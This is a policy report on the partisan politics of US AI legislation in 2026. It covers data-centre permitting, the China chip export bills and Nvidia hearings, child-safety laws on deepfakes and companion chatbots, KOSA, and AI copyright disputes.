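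The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance the bill, but only 62 to 33 to pass it ten days later. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December and sent it to Trump, who had strongly supported it. The law has "Bipartisan" in its name, and the White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) calls it a victory for both parties, which is only partly true. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote the bill, and 15 senators from the Democratic caucus voted for it. In the House, however, Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) counts 46 Democrats in favour and 165 against. The other House members voted 203 to 11 in favour. Support was thus about 22% among Democrats and 95% among everyone else.

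The gap had little to do with who should pay for data centres' power. In KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026), Christy Goldfuss of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposed the bill, said both sides agreed on building transmission faster and charging data centres more for it. She said those measures made up "about a quarter of the bill" and the rest rewrote environmental laws. According to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026), the bill sets a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews and gives opponents 150 days to bring many legal challenges. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who has her own framework for frontier AI, objected to weaker protections for clean water and tribal rights. Ed Markey of Massachusetts did complain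 about data centres themselves, calling the bill a "greased-up slip n' slide" for approving them.

Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat who helped write the bill, thinks it will cut emissions by connecting more wind and solar power, while Trump expects it to get pipelines and mines built. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists told KIOS that each side was betting "their stuff is going to win out". Jacobson and colleagues' term "pseudo-consensus" fits rather well, except that this law is far from weak.

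Other proposals address only cost. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, introduced a House bill in April 2026 that would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, a principle the White House now also publicly endorses. A Republican could support this bill without voting for anything else Democrats want. Sanders's bill for a national moratorium on building data centres is much harder to support because it would stop projects even in places that want them.

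### Does this anger help safety bills?

People who dislike data centres could become allies of people who want frontier developers to test their models. The best evidence for this is the fight over the state-law moratorium, a 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. When the Senate removed it by 99 to 1, Scenic America's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Remove AI Regulation Moratorium* (2025) welcomed the vote as a victory over "ugly and energy-intensive data centers". Scenic America campaigns to protect landscapes and had no obvious interest in audits of AI models. It joined the coalition because it believed the moratorium might apply to local zoning, though whether it would have is debatable.

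The same proposal also shows how data centres can make an AI vote partisan. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* attacks House Republicans for voting for the budget bill that contained the proposal, which it says would have left residents defenceless against data centres. This may be effective campaigning, but it also gives a Republican who is open to safety rules reason to expect that Democrats will use the subject against her anyway.

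An experiment by Brodeur and colleagues offers some evidence on whether environmental complaints spread to other views of AI. In 2025 they gave some of 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's energy use and emissions, and others a text about how AI could save energy. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for stricter rules on AI companies from −100 to 100. The control group averaged about 42. The text about energy use and emissions raised support by 5.4 points. The text about saving energy lowered it by 4.2, but that drop was not statistically significant. The results were similar whether the text quoted a scientist or a journalist.

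Even the 5.4-point effect depends on the choice of statistical test. The researchers had predicted its direction, so their one-sided test was legitimate, but an ordinary two-sided test would have put the result just outside the usual threshold for significance. The rules in question were also environmental, and someone who wants an AI company to limit its emissions may have no opinion on whether it should test a model for hacking ability.

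Another result from the experiment is more encouraging for safety campaigners. People who had read about AI's energy use also became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity, by 10.5 points on the same kind of scale, although the text hadn't mentioned any danger to humanity. A bad impression of AI's energy use may carry over to the technology as a whole. The experiment didn't test whether such an impression lasts, or whether it survives a party leader's opposition.

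Outside the experiment, the carry-over looks weaker. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the campaign in Upper Sandusky as president of Farm Action, says she doesn't oppose AI in general. She objects to tax breaks and the lack of public input, and a town can settle both without restricting AI models. A 25-megawatt cap in Ohio may send a data centre to another state, where the developer can train the same system. Similarly, substituters want heavy regulation of AI, but safety rules may not protect their jobs, because a safe model that passes every audit could replace them just as quickly as a dangerous one.

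The exit polls can't settle the question either. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The poll asked about the two subjects together, so it doesn't distinguish voters angry about their electricity bills from voters afraid of losing control of AI.

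So far this anger has done more to stop things, such as a data centre or perhaps a ban on state AI laws, than to pass rules for frontier developers. A loose coalition can block something without agreeing on what should happen instead. To pass a safety bill, its members would have to agree on tests and on who checks the results. The bill would also need time in committees that are now dealing with layoffs and electricity prices. Democrats such as Warner are trying to address all these issues at once, with proposals for retraining, data-centre disclosure and model testing all released in July 2026. A Republican who wants only the testing will find it easier to support as a separate bill.

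## How does competition with China shape each party's position?

Most Republicans in Congress cite competition with China as a reason not to put new rules on AI developers. Many also cite it as a reason to stop Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its best chips to China. Democrats mostly reject the first argument and agree with the second. The White House wants few rules at home and has allowed more chip sales to China than either group would like.

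### The case against safety rules

Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, told NOTUS that AI is "a national security issue, and a China issue". Announcing a hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said more bluntly that America should beat China through innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of such rhetoric. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump similarly claimed that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if they are to win, as quoted by Reyner (2025) in *Fabrizio Poll*.

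One argument against AI safety laws is that complying with them slows American developers, that different rules in each state add to the cost, and that China gains as a result. People who make this argument usually also believe that a Chinese lead would itself be dangerous, so they see themselves as weighing one safety risk against another.

Complying with a safety law must cost a frontier developer something, but there appears to be no public estimate of how much. In his order, Trump stressed the burden on startups, but a law that covers only frontier developers would exempt nearly all startups.

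The complaint about state laws is better supported. Aalok Mehta, who runs an AI centre at the Washington research institute CSIS, writes in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* that states considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100. He says differing state laws on privacy and data breaches already burden companies, especially small ones, and supports a single federal standard in principle. But he finds "little evidence to date" that state laws have much effect on the pace of AI development. The 100-plus laws also cover deepfakes, children's safety and much else, so the total overstates how many conflicting safety rules a frontier developer faces.

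Whether China would gain from a rule depends on the kind of delay it causes. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, and each new model needs an audit that takes a month. If the company's researchers keep working on the next model during the audit, every release comes a month late and the lead stays at five months. If they have to stop, they lose another month with each model, and the lead is gone after six models. A legislator can share all of Cruz's fears and still support an audit that doesn't hold up research.

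### The reply from supporters of rules

Supporters of rules say light duties put little burden on frontier developers. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident need not delay a release. The leaders of six companies also agreed to outside audits in the September accord, which suggests they don't expect audits to make them lose the race. But a voluntary promise binds a company less than a legal duty, because the company can drop it when a rival gets close.

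Supporters also argue that a lead is worth little if China can steal the model. This reply is probably the most likely to persuade Republicans, but it justifies stronger security rather than safety testing. A company could fully protect its model from theft without ever checking whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Finally, an accident could turn the public against AI. Mehta argues that overriding state laws before a federal standard exists would deepen Americans' distrust of AI and slow their adoption of it, while China invests heavily in adoption. An accident with an American model would presumably damage trust more than an executive order would, though no one knows how much more.

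Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the idea of an AI race with China may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities. That doesn't fully answer Cruz, since China could benefit from American delays whatever its priorities are. The Chinese public's support for regulating AI was among the highest of the seven countries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, although the Chinese government may not act on it.

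### How much voters care about the race

Republican voters care more than Democratic voters about the United States leading the world in AI. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said this was extremely or very important, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Many voters doubt that the United States is ahead now, since 36% thought China was more advanced and only 12% thought the United States was.

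People can care about competing with China without putting it ahead of safety. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in the autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

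Politico's *Poll* of May 2026 shows that the argument for beating China on AI divides Trump's voters. Respondents chose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster, and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety.

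The same poll found other disagreements among Trump voters:

- **Jobs:** 51% of non-MAGA Trump voters and 42% of MAGA voters thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates.
- **China:** 55% of MAGA voters said the administration had done enough to ensure that the United States leads on AI, compared with 43% of other Trump voters and 26% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris.
- **Trump's agenda:** only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles that companies would work out in practice.

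Other polls that mention China found similar results. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April by the polling firm Change Research preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that in an AI Policy Institute poll two years earlier, 75% of each party preferred a careful approach over racing ahead. That question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal few people would oppose.

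#### Does a "race with China" message change minds?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether such a message lowers support for safety rules. The polls can't show this because pollsters asked every respondent about the trade-off, so there is no comparison group that considered the rules without hearing about China.

The closest experiment, GovAI's older *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested how different messages about an AI arms race with China affected Americans' views on military investment and cooperation. Most of the messages had little effect, but one produced a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. This is a reason to doubt that talk of a race automatically makes people want to race, but it provides little evidence about support for audits.

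### The chip bills

The Trump administration has let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case, but chips from the next generation, Blackwell, remain off limits. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to records that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released in November. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, and approval doesn't prove a chip was delivered. Even so, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, said "we are arming China", according to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026).

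In 2025, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and congressional negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill.

Restrictions did better in 2026. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2, as Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports. By July, supporters were trying to put it and two related bills into the annual defence bill, and Beijing had objected, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In early December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to include all three. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia,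 chip sales*, describes what they would do:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and make it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced chips remotely in other countries' data centres.
- **Chip Security Act:** require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- **MATCH Act:** restrict the chipmaking tools that foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML can sell to China, after a period of negotiation with allied governments.

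The OVERWATCH bill has become stricter since it was introduced in the House. The original version gave Congress 30 days' notice of certain export licences and let it block them by joint resolution, which a president can veto. With an outright ban, Congress wouldn't have to block each licence separately. None of this is law yet, and Eastland's account of the deal relies on unnamed sources, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

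Opponents of the bills also cite competition with China. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears that chip controls will help Huawei in the same way, and notes that it shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite example is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures are weaker evidence, because China wants its own chip industry anyway and Huawei might have grown almost as fast without the controls.

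### The Nvidia hearings

US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, helped smuggle Nvidia chips to China.

On 1 December, leaders of two House committees questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours, and the next day they questioned the company's general counsel, Tim Teter. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" to national security. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, was equally unimpressed. Teter had said that Alice Huang once asked for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China, which Jensen Huang hadn't mentioned.

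Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* recounts that he had told Bloomberg a year before the hearing that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. When Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, Huang replied that he didn't know the bill's details.

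The Senate Banking Committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, said that anyone looking for bipartisanship had found it. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, its senior Democrat, treated chips as separate from the wider argument about AI regulation. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records her saying that whatever people think of AI regulation, nobody she has met wants to let China's military "use America's own AI technology against us".

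They disagreed more about blame. Warren accused the administration of allowing the sales and listed donations that might explain it, including Huang's $1 million for Trump's inauguration and Nvidia's $25 million pledge for his White House ballroom. Scott's opening statement didn't mention the president. But Republicans have put some pressure on the administration, since the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear on 17 December.

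Warren also tried to extend the agreement to other AI laws. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), she argues that Huang's conduct shows why technology executives can't police themselves. But AP finds no clear consensus on which safety measures could make it into a final bill.

### Why chips unite the parties and audits divide them

A Republican who cares most about competition with China can consistently vote for limits on chip exports, which are meant to slow China, and against audits, which may slow American companies. Democrats care less about winning that competition, but they can also vote for the export limits because they distrust Nvidia, fear China's military, or object to Trump's ties with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

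The two policies also create different opponents. Chip limits mainly hurt Nvidia and a few other sellers, and might even make chips easier for American AI developers to buy, while audits apply to every frontier developer. The Commerce Department already licenses exports, but mandatory audits would give the government a new power over companies at home. Jacobson and colleagues found a wide party gap among state legislators over expanding government's capacity to deal with AI.

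Trump's position makes it easier for Republicans to break with the White House on chips, even though Frances Lee's research suggests that his involvement should divide the parties. He has repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips, so a Republican can vote for the OVERWATCH Act and claim to agree with him. That's harder with compulsory audits, because Trump prefers companies to police themselves. The scandal doesn't explain the agreement on chips, since the 42 to 2 committee vote came ten months before it.

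A safety bill might win some of the same Republicans if it treated a dangerous model as a security threat. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a campaign group that favours regulation, asked 750 Republican voters in May about a new AI system that national security experts had found to pose a serious cyber or biological threat, and 81% said the government should be able to delay its release. But the question assumed that experts had already found the danger. An audit has to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, and a Republican senator may still ask how much time the audit would give China.

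## Why does child protection still draw votes from both parties?

In April 2025, three months after Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order, the House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 to 2. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. A year later, a Senate committee voted 22 to 0 to ban companion chatbots for children. Republicans and Democrats agree fairly easily that AI can harm children but find it much harder to agree on what companies should have to do about it.

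### The Take It Down Act

Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill in the Senate, and Republican Maria Elvira Salazar and Democrat Madeleine Dean led it in the House. The text, printed in the Congressional Record as *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025), covers a fake only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real image. Publishing one can bring up to two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Websites that host users' posts must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and try to remove identical copies.

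The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rules. The FTC (2026) announced in May that enforcement had begun. It has also warned 12 companies that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The companies' "nudify" tools turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes.

The bill's supporters could point to a specific gap in the law. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, told the House about a teacher in his district who had used AI and yearbook photos to make sexual images of students. Bilirakis said the authorities couldn't charge the man for all of the images because the existing law covered only real ones. Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a boy at her school made fake images of her, campaigned for the bill, and Melania Trump brought her to the president's address to Congress in March 2025.

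The White House's prominent role evidently didn't reduce Democratic votes for the bill, although Frances Lee's research suggests it should have. One likely reason is that Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024 (The 19th, 2025), so Democrats had a claim to it before Trump returned to office. Dean told the House it "is still my bill" and also thanked the president and First Lady.

Most of the industry didn't fight the TAKE IT DOWN Act either. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk* lists Meta, Google and TikTok among more than 120 supporting organisations. Salazar still warned "Big Tech" from the House floor that it would have to comply. But the law doesn't require developers of image generators to test them.

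### The chatbot bills

Two deaths did much to draw Congress's attention to chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Their parents sued the companies and testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025. Character.AI settled with Setzer's family and others in January 2026. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), an NPR story published by KERA News, reports at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many involving children.

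Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would stop companies from offering minors companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, emotional support or therapy. It would also impose criminal fines of $250,000 per offence on companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with children or push them towards self-harm.

The committee approved the bill unanimously after its sponsors narrowed it, much as Idaho's legislators did with their bill on pretrial software. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), the first draft would have required age checks for AI systems generally and made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that might have sexual conversations with a minor. The amended bill requires age checks only for companion chatbots and softens the criminal ban. Cruz and California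 Democrat Alex Padilla voted for it but wanted further changes.

Several other bills are gentler. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) and News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describe two of them, and the House passed another as part of a larger package.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
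|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | No companion chatbots for under-18s, with age checks | Passed committee 22–0 in April; no floor vote found |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Part of the House's KIDS Act | Tell minors they are talking to AI, give crisis hotline details and suggest breaks | Passed the House in June; not law |
| SAFE KIDS Act | John Curtis (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Put child safety, privacy and parents' control first | Introduced in June; not law |
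| Companion chatbot bill | Andy Kim (Democrat) and Jon Husted (Republican) | Parental safeguards, and no romance with minors or encouragement of self-harm | Introduced in July; not law |

States have moved faster. California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025, and KERA News reports that Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington took up bills largely modelled on it. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns of a patchwork of laws that would burden companies without doing much for children.

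### Why the parties agree

The most obvious reason is that child protection has identifiable victims. A senator voting on the GUARD Act could look at the parents of a child who had died, whereas auditing a frontier model might prevent a disaster that hasn't happened. But identifiable victims can't be the whole explanation, because parents of children killed in school shootings have also spoken to Congress, and gun control is still among the most partisan issues in the country.

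Whom lawmakers blame probably matters more. Gun owners are an important part of the Republican coalition, but neither party's voters have much loyalty to chatbot companies. A Republican can attack these companies without attacking her own supporters. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley compares the chatbots' conduct to sexual grooming and says a human who did the same would be in jail. Blumenthal told the committee that AI companies can't be trusted to follow their consciences.

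The harm also fits each party's existing concerns. The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* quotes the office of Blake Moore, the Utah Republican who introduced the GUARD Act in the House, saying that culture is pushing young people to rely on chatbots for connection. That is a complaint about family and upbringing. A Democrat can support the same ban as consumer protection against a dangerous product. The GUARD Act is hardly a weak measure, which counts against calling this agreement a "pseudo-consensus," as Jacobson and colleagues might.

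A Republican who dislikes regulation may also find it easier to support restricting children's access than restricting what adults can buy. The law already treats children differently from adults in many ways. A person can think that a 14-year-old shouldn't have a chatbot posing as a therapist without accepting a general theory of AI regulation.

### Age checks and lawsuits

The agreement weakens when a bill meant for children affects adults. A company can't keep minors off a companion chatbot without checking the ages of its other users. The GUARD Act would let companies check ages with a government ID, or with information users have already given to a bank, operating system or app store. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* lists limits on how companies may collect, keep and share this data, but the limits didn't fully reassure Padilla. The Software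 and Information Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the bill partly because of large-scale ID collection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often disagrees with industry, also raised privacy and free-speech concerns.

Another difficulty is how far to allow private lawsuits. Blumenthal has a separate bipartisan bill that would let families sue technology companies even if the families had agreed to private arbitration. The House's KIDS Act instead leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general, and some critics fear the act would make it harder to sue social media companies over their products' design.

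A few words in Colorado's 2026 chatbot law can affect liability. The law requires companies to take "technically feasible" measures against sexual content when they know a user is a minor. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer for families suing AI companies, told NPR that this leaves companies to decide what is feasible. A court could presumably reject a company's claim that a measure wasn't feasible, but the family would first have to argue about engineering with the people who built the product.

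### The Kids Online Safety Act

A near-unanimous Senate vote does not guarantee that a child protection bill will become law. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never held a floor vote on it, even though Elon Musk endorsed the bill in the final weeks of that Congress.

KOSA is mainly about social media. It would let children and parents turn off features such as infinite scrolling and opt out of algorithmic recommendations. Its most disputed provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing their features to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, suicide and compulsive use.

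Supporters say the duty applies to a product's design, while opponents fear it would restrict lawful speech. Both have a point, because a recommendation algorithm is part of the design but what it recommends is speech. A platform worried about being sued over eating disorders might hide not only posts that promote starvation but also a support group for people recovering from anorexia, because its software can't reliably tell the two apart.

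The House wrote its own version, which would replace the duty of care with a requirement that platforms have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" for four kinds of harm: violent threats, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and financial scams. It leaves out several mental health harms in the Senate bill (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). The change reduces the risk to lawful speech but excludes much of what many grieving parents want Congress to address.

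Preemption divided the House as well. The first version of the KIDS Act, which contained the House version of KOSA, would have overridden similar state laws, and it only narrowly got out of committee in March 2026. Republican chair Brett Guthrie and senior Democrat Frank Pallone then agreed on a text that leaves stricter state laws in place, makes it harder for platforms to claim they didn't know a user was a minor, and adds a children's privacy bill. The House passed it by 267 to 117 on 29 June. The last two changes may have helped win the extra support, along with the change on preemption.

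On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, several senators had called the House package "toothless". On 30 September Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul couldn't have stopped the bill alone in an ordinary vote, but holding one could have taken days of the Senate's time, and Senate leaders haven't scheduled one.

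In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general, including those of Utah and California, which rarely agree on other issues, urged Congress to pass the Senate version of KOSA, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) reported that the bill had not had a floor vote as of 30 November, though some senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill. If that fails, KOSA must start again in January without its Republican co-author, Marsha Blackburn, who is leaving to become governor of Tennessee.

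The National Law Review puts children's online safety among the measures most likely to pass in the next Congress. Blumenthal expects the Senate's version to do better under Democratic majorities. That is plausible for the Senate, but Pallone helped write the House alternative, so a Democratic House may not simply accept Blumenthal's version.

### Does child protection help frontier safety law?

Child protection could help safety legislation most with liability. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, are "a product" and that reckless developers should pay if an agent crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* notes that he didn't know whether AI threatens humanity's existence. A Republican who already wants companies held responsible for what their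 chatbots tell teenagers could support his proposal without knowing that either. But Hawley had criticised the industry for years, so his example doesn't show that child protection changes minds. At the same hearing, Republicans Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed competition with China.

Audits and testing have some precedent too. The House's version of KOSA, which 267 members voted for, requires platforms to have an outside audit of whether they follow the law. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they test for and monitor harm, as The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots* recounts. Neither measure checks whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, but both make it harder to argue that the government should not examine how these companies operate.

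Weak child-safety laws could also make stronger rules look less urgent. A source told NPR that Google worked on Colorado's bill with a health non-profit, and a Republican legislator said that a Google lobbyist had asked them to sponsor it. The final law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, including those inside search engines. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, calls it "a chatbot law that exempts chatbots". She suggests that ChatGPT might be exempt as a tool for developers, which seems doubtful for a product that so many families use. Google's Gemini has a stronger claim to an exemption, because the bill's Democratic sponsor, Sean Camacho, mentioned it when he explained why the exemptions were necessary. Legislators can now tell worried parents that the state has acted, though there's no evidence yet that the law has reduced demand for tougher rules in Colorado.

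The larger risk for frontier safety is that Congress will pass child safety measures in exchange for limits on state AI laws. Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules* describes reported Senate talks, led by Blackburn, on a package that would combine KOSA and other popular measures with such limits. Depending on the wording, the limits could override state laws on frontier models. The 2025 talks on a moratorium on state AI laws had already included a proposed exemption for child safety. KOSA's supporters may resist such a deal, since the 45 attorneys general endorsed the Senate bill partly because it lets states go further. But a senator who has spent years promising parents a vote on KOSA would find it hard to reject the package over a clause about frontier models.

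## Where do the parties stand on copyright and privacy?

Views on copyright don't follow party lines. The main Senate bill against AI imitations of people's voices and faces has eight Democratic and eight Republican sponsors, and several Republicans want AI companies to get permission for training data even though Trump has dismissed the idea. Privacy is more partisan. Members of both parties say they want a national privacy law, but they disagree over whether it should override state laws and whether people should be able to sue companies that break it. The same two disagreements arise over AI safety bills.

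### What authors and developers are fighting over

To train a language model, a developer copies an enormous amount of text. The software then finds statistical relationships in the text and uses them to generate new text, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Senate Bill Would Prohibit Use of Personal Identifying Information*. Copyright lets authors control who copies their work, so the developer needs permission unless an exception applies.

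Developers rely on the fair use exception. American judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Developers stress the purpose, because a model can learn from a novel without republishing it, while authors point to the market, where novels the model produces may compete with theirs.

If training isn't fair use, developers need licences. Some already pay news organisations and publishers for access to their archives. Licensing everything would be much harder, since a model may be trained on millions of works whose owners are difficult to find.

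In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that its library of pirated copies was not. Another judge ruled for Meta the same week, but warned that training without permission would often be illegal. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. Fair use was still unsettled in late November 2026, according to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026).

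Some opponents of new legislation have no stake in the AI industry. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, McSherry and Noble (2026), who work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, concede that the lawsuits are easy to see as David against Goliath but reject that view. Opponents of legislation often argue that only the largest companies could afford to license everything, so a law meant to restrain those companies might protect them from smaller rivals.

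### Trump against some of his own senators

On 9 May 2025 the US Copyright Office released a draft report concluding that some AI training is fair use, but that commercial developers exceed fair use when they use vast numbers of works, especially pirated ones, to make material that competes with the originals. The next day the White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said the timing was no coincidence. It may have been a coincidence, because Trump had fired her boss, the Librarian of Congress, on 8 May over complaints unrelated to AI. Perlmutter sued to keep her job.

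In July, Josh Hawley held a Senate hearing on what he called the industry's mass theft of copyrighted works and said Congress had to act (McDermott, 2025, *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies’ Mass Theft*). In testimony described by Giella, the lawyer Maxwell Pritt accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in American history, and the novelist David Baldacci said that seeing an AI system imitate his plots felt like theft. The hearing came three weeks after the Anthropic ruling, which had made piracy the industry's weakest point, and Hawley could attack piracy without settling whether a company may train on a book it has bought.

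Five days later, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025, text in AGORA). The bill would create a federal tort, allowing people to sue over the use of their data without "express, prior consent". Training a generative AI system would count as a use. The data would include any copyrighted work by an individual, registered or not. That would be a considerable change, because American authors normally have to register a work before they can sue over it.

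National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) concludes that the senators' bill would make the fair use defence effectively meaningless. A developer that had trained on someone's blog would have to show that the blogger had agreed beforehand, rather than that the copying was fair. The bill does not appear to have received a committee vote.

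Trump took the opposite view that week. In *Hawley, Blumenthal introduce AI protection bill* (2025), Axios expected his administration's upcoming AI action plan to avoid copyright. The plan did, but Trump raised the issue at its launch on 23 July. He said it was "not doable" to pay for every book or article a model learns from, and pointed out that China doesn't pay. He added that AI still shouldn't plagiarise.

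Republicans continued to sponsor copyright bills after his remarks. The next day Hawley and Marsha Blackburn joined the Democrats Peter Welch and Adam Schiff in proposing the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright owners demand records showing whether a developer had used their work. In February 2026 Schiff and the Utah Republican John Curtis introduced the CLEAR Act, which the Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), a group that favours strong intellectual property rights, welcomed as a step towards transparency. Both bills are much milder than Hawley and Blumenthal's because they would help authors find out about copying without deciding whether it was legal.

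### NO FAKES and the music industry

Copyright protects a song and a recording of it, but not the sound of the singer's voice. A fake Drake song made with AI might therefore not infringe copyright if it copies none of his lyrics, melodies or recordings. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone an intellectual property right in their own voice and likeness.

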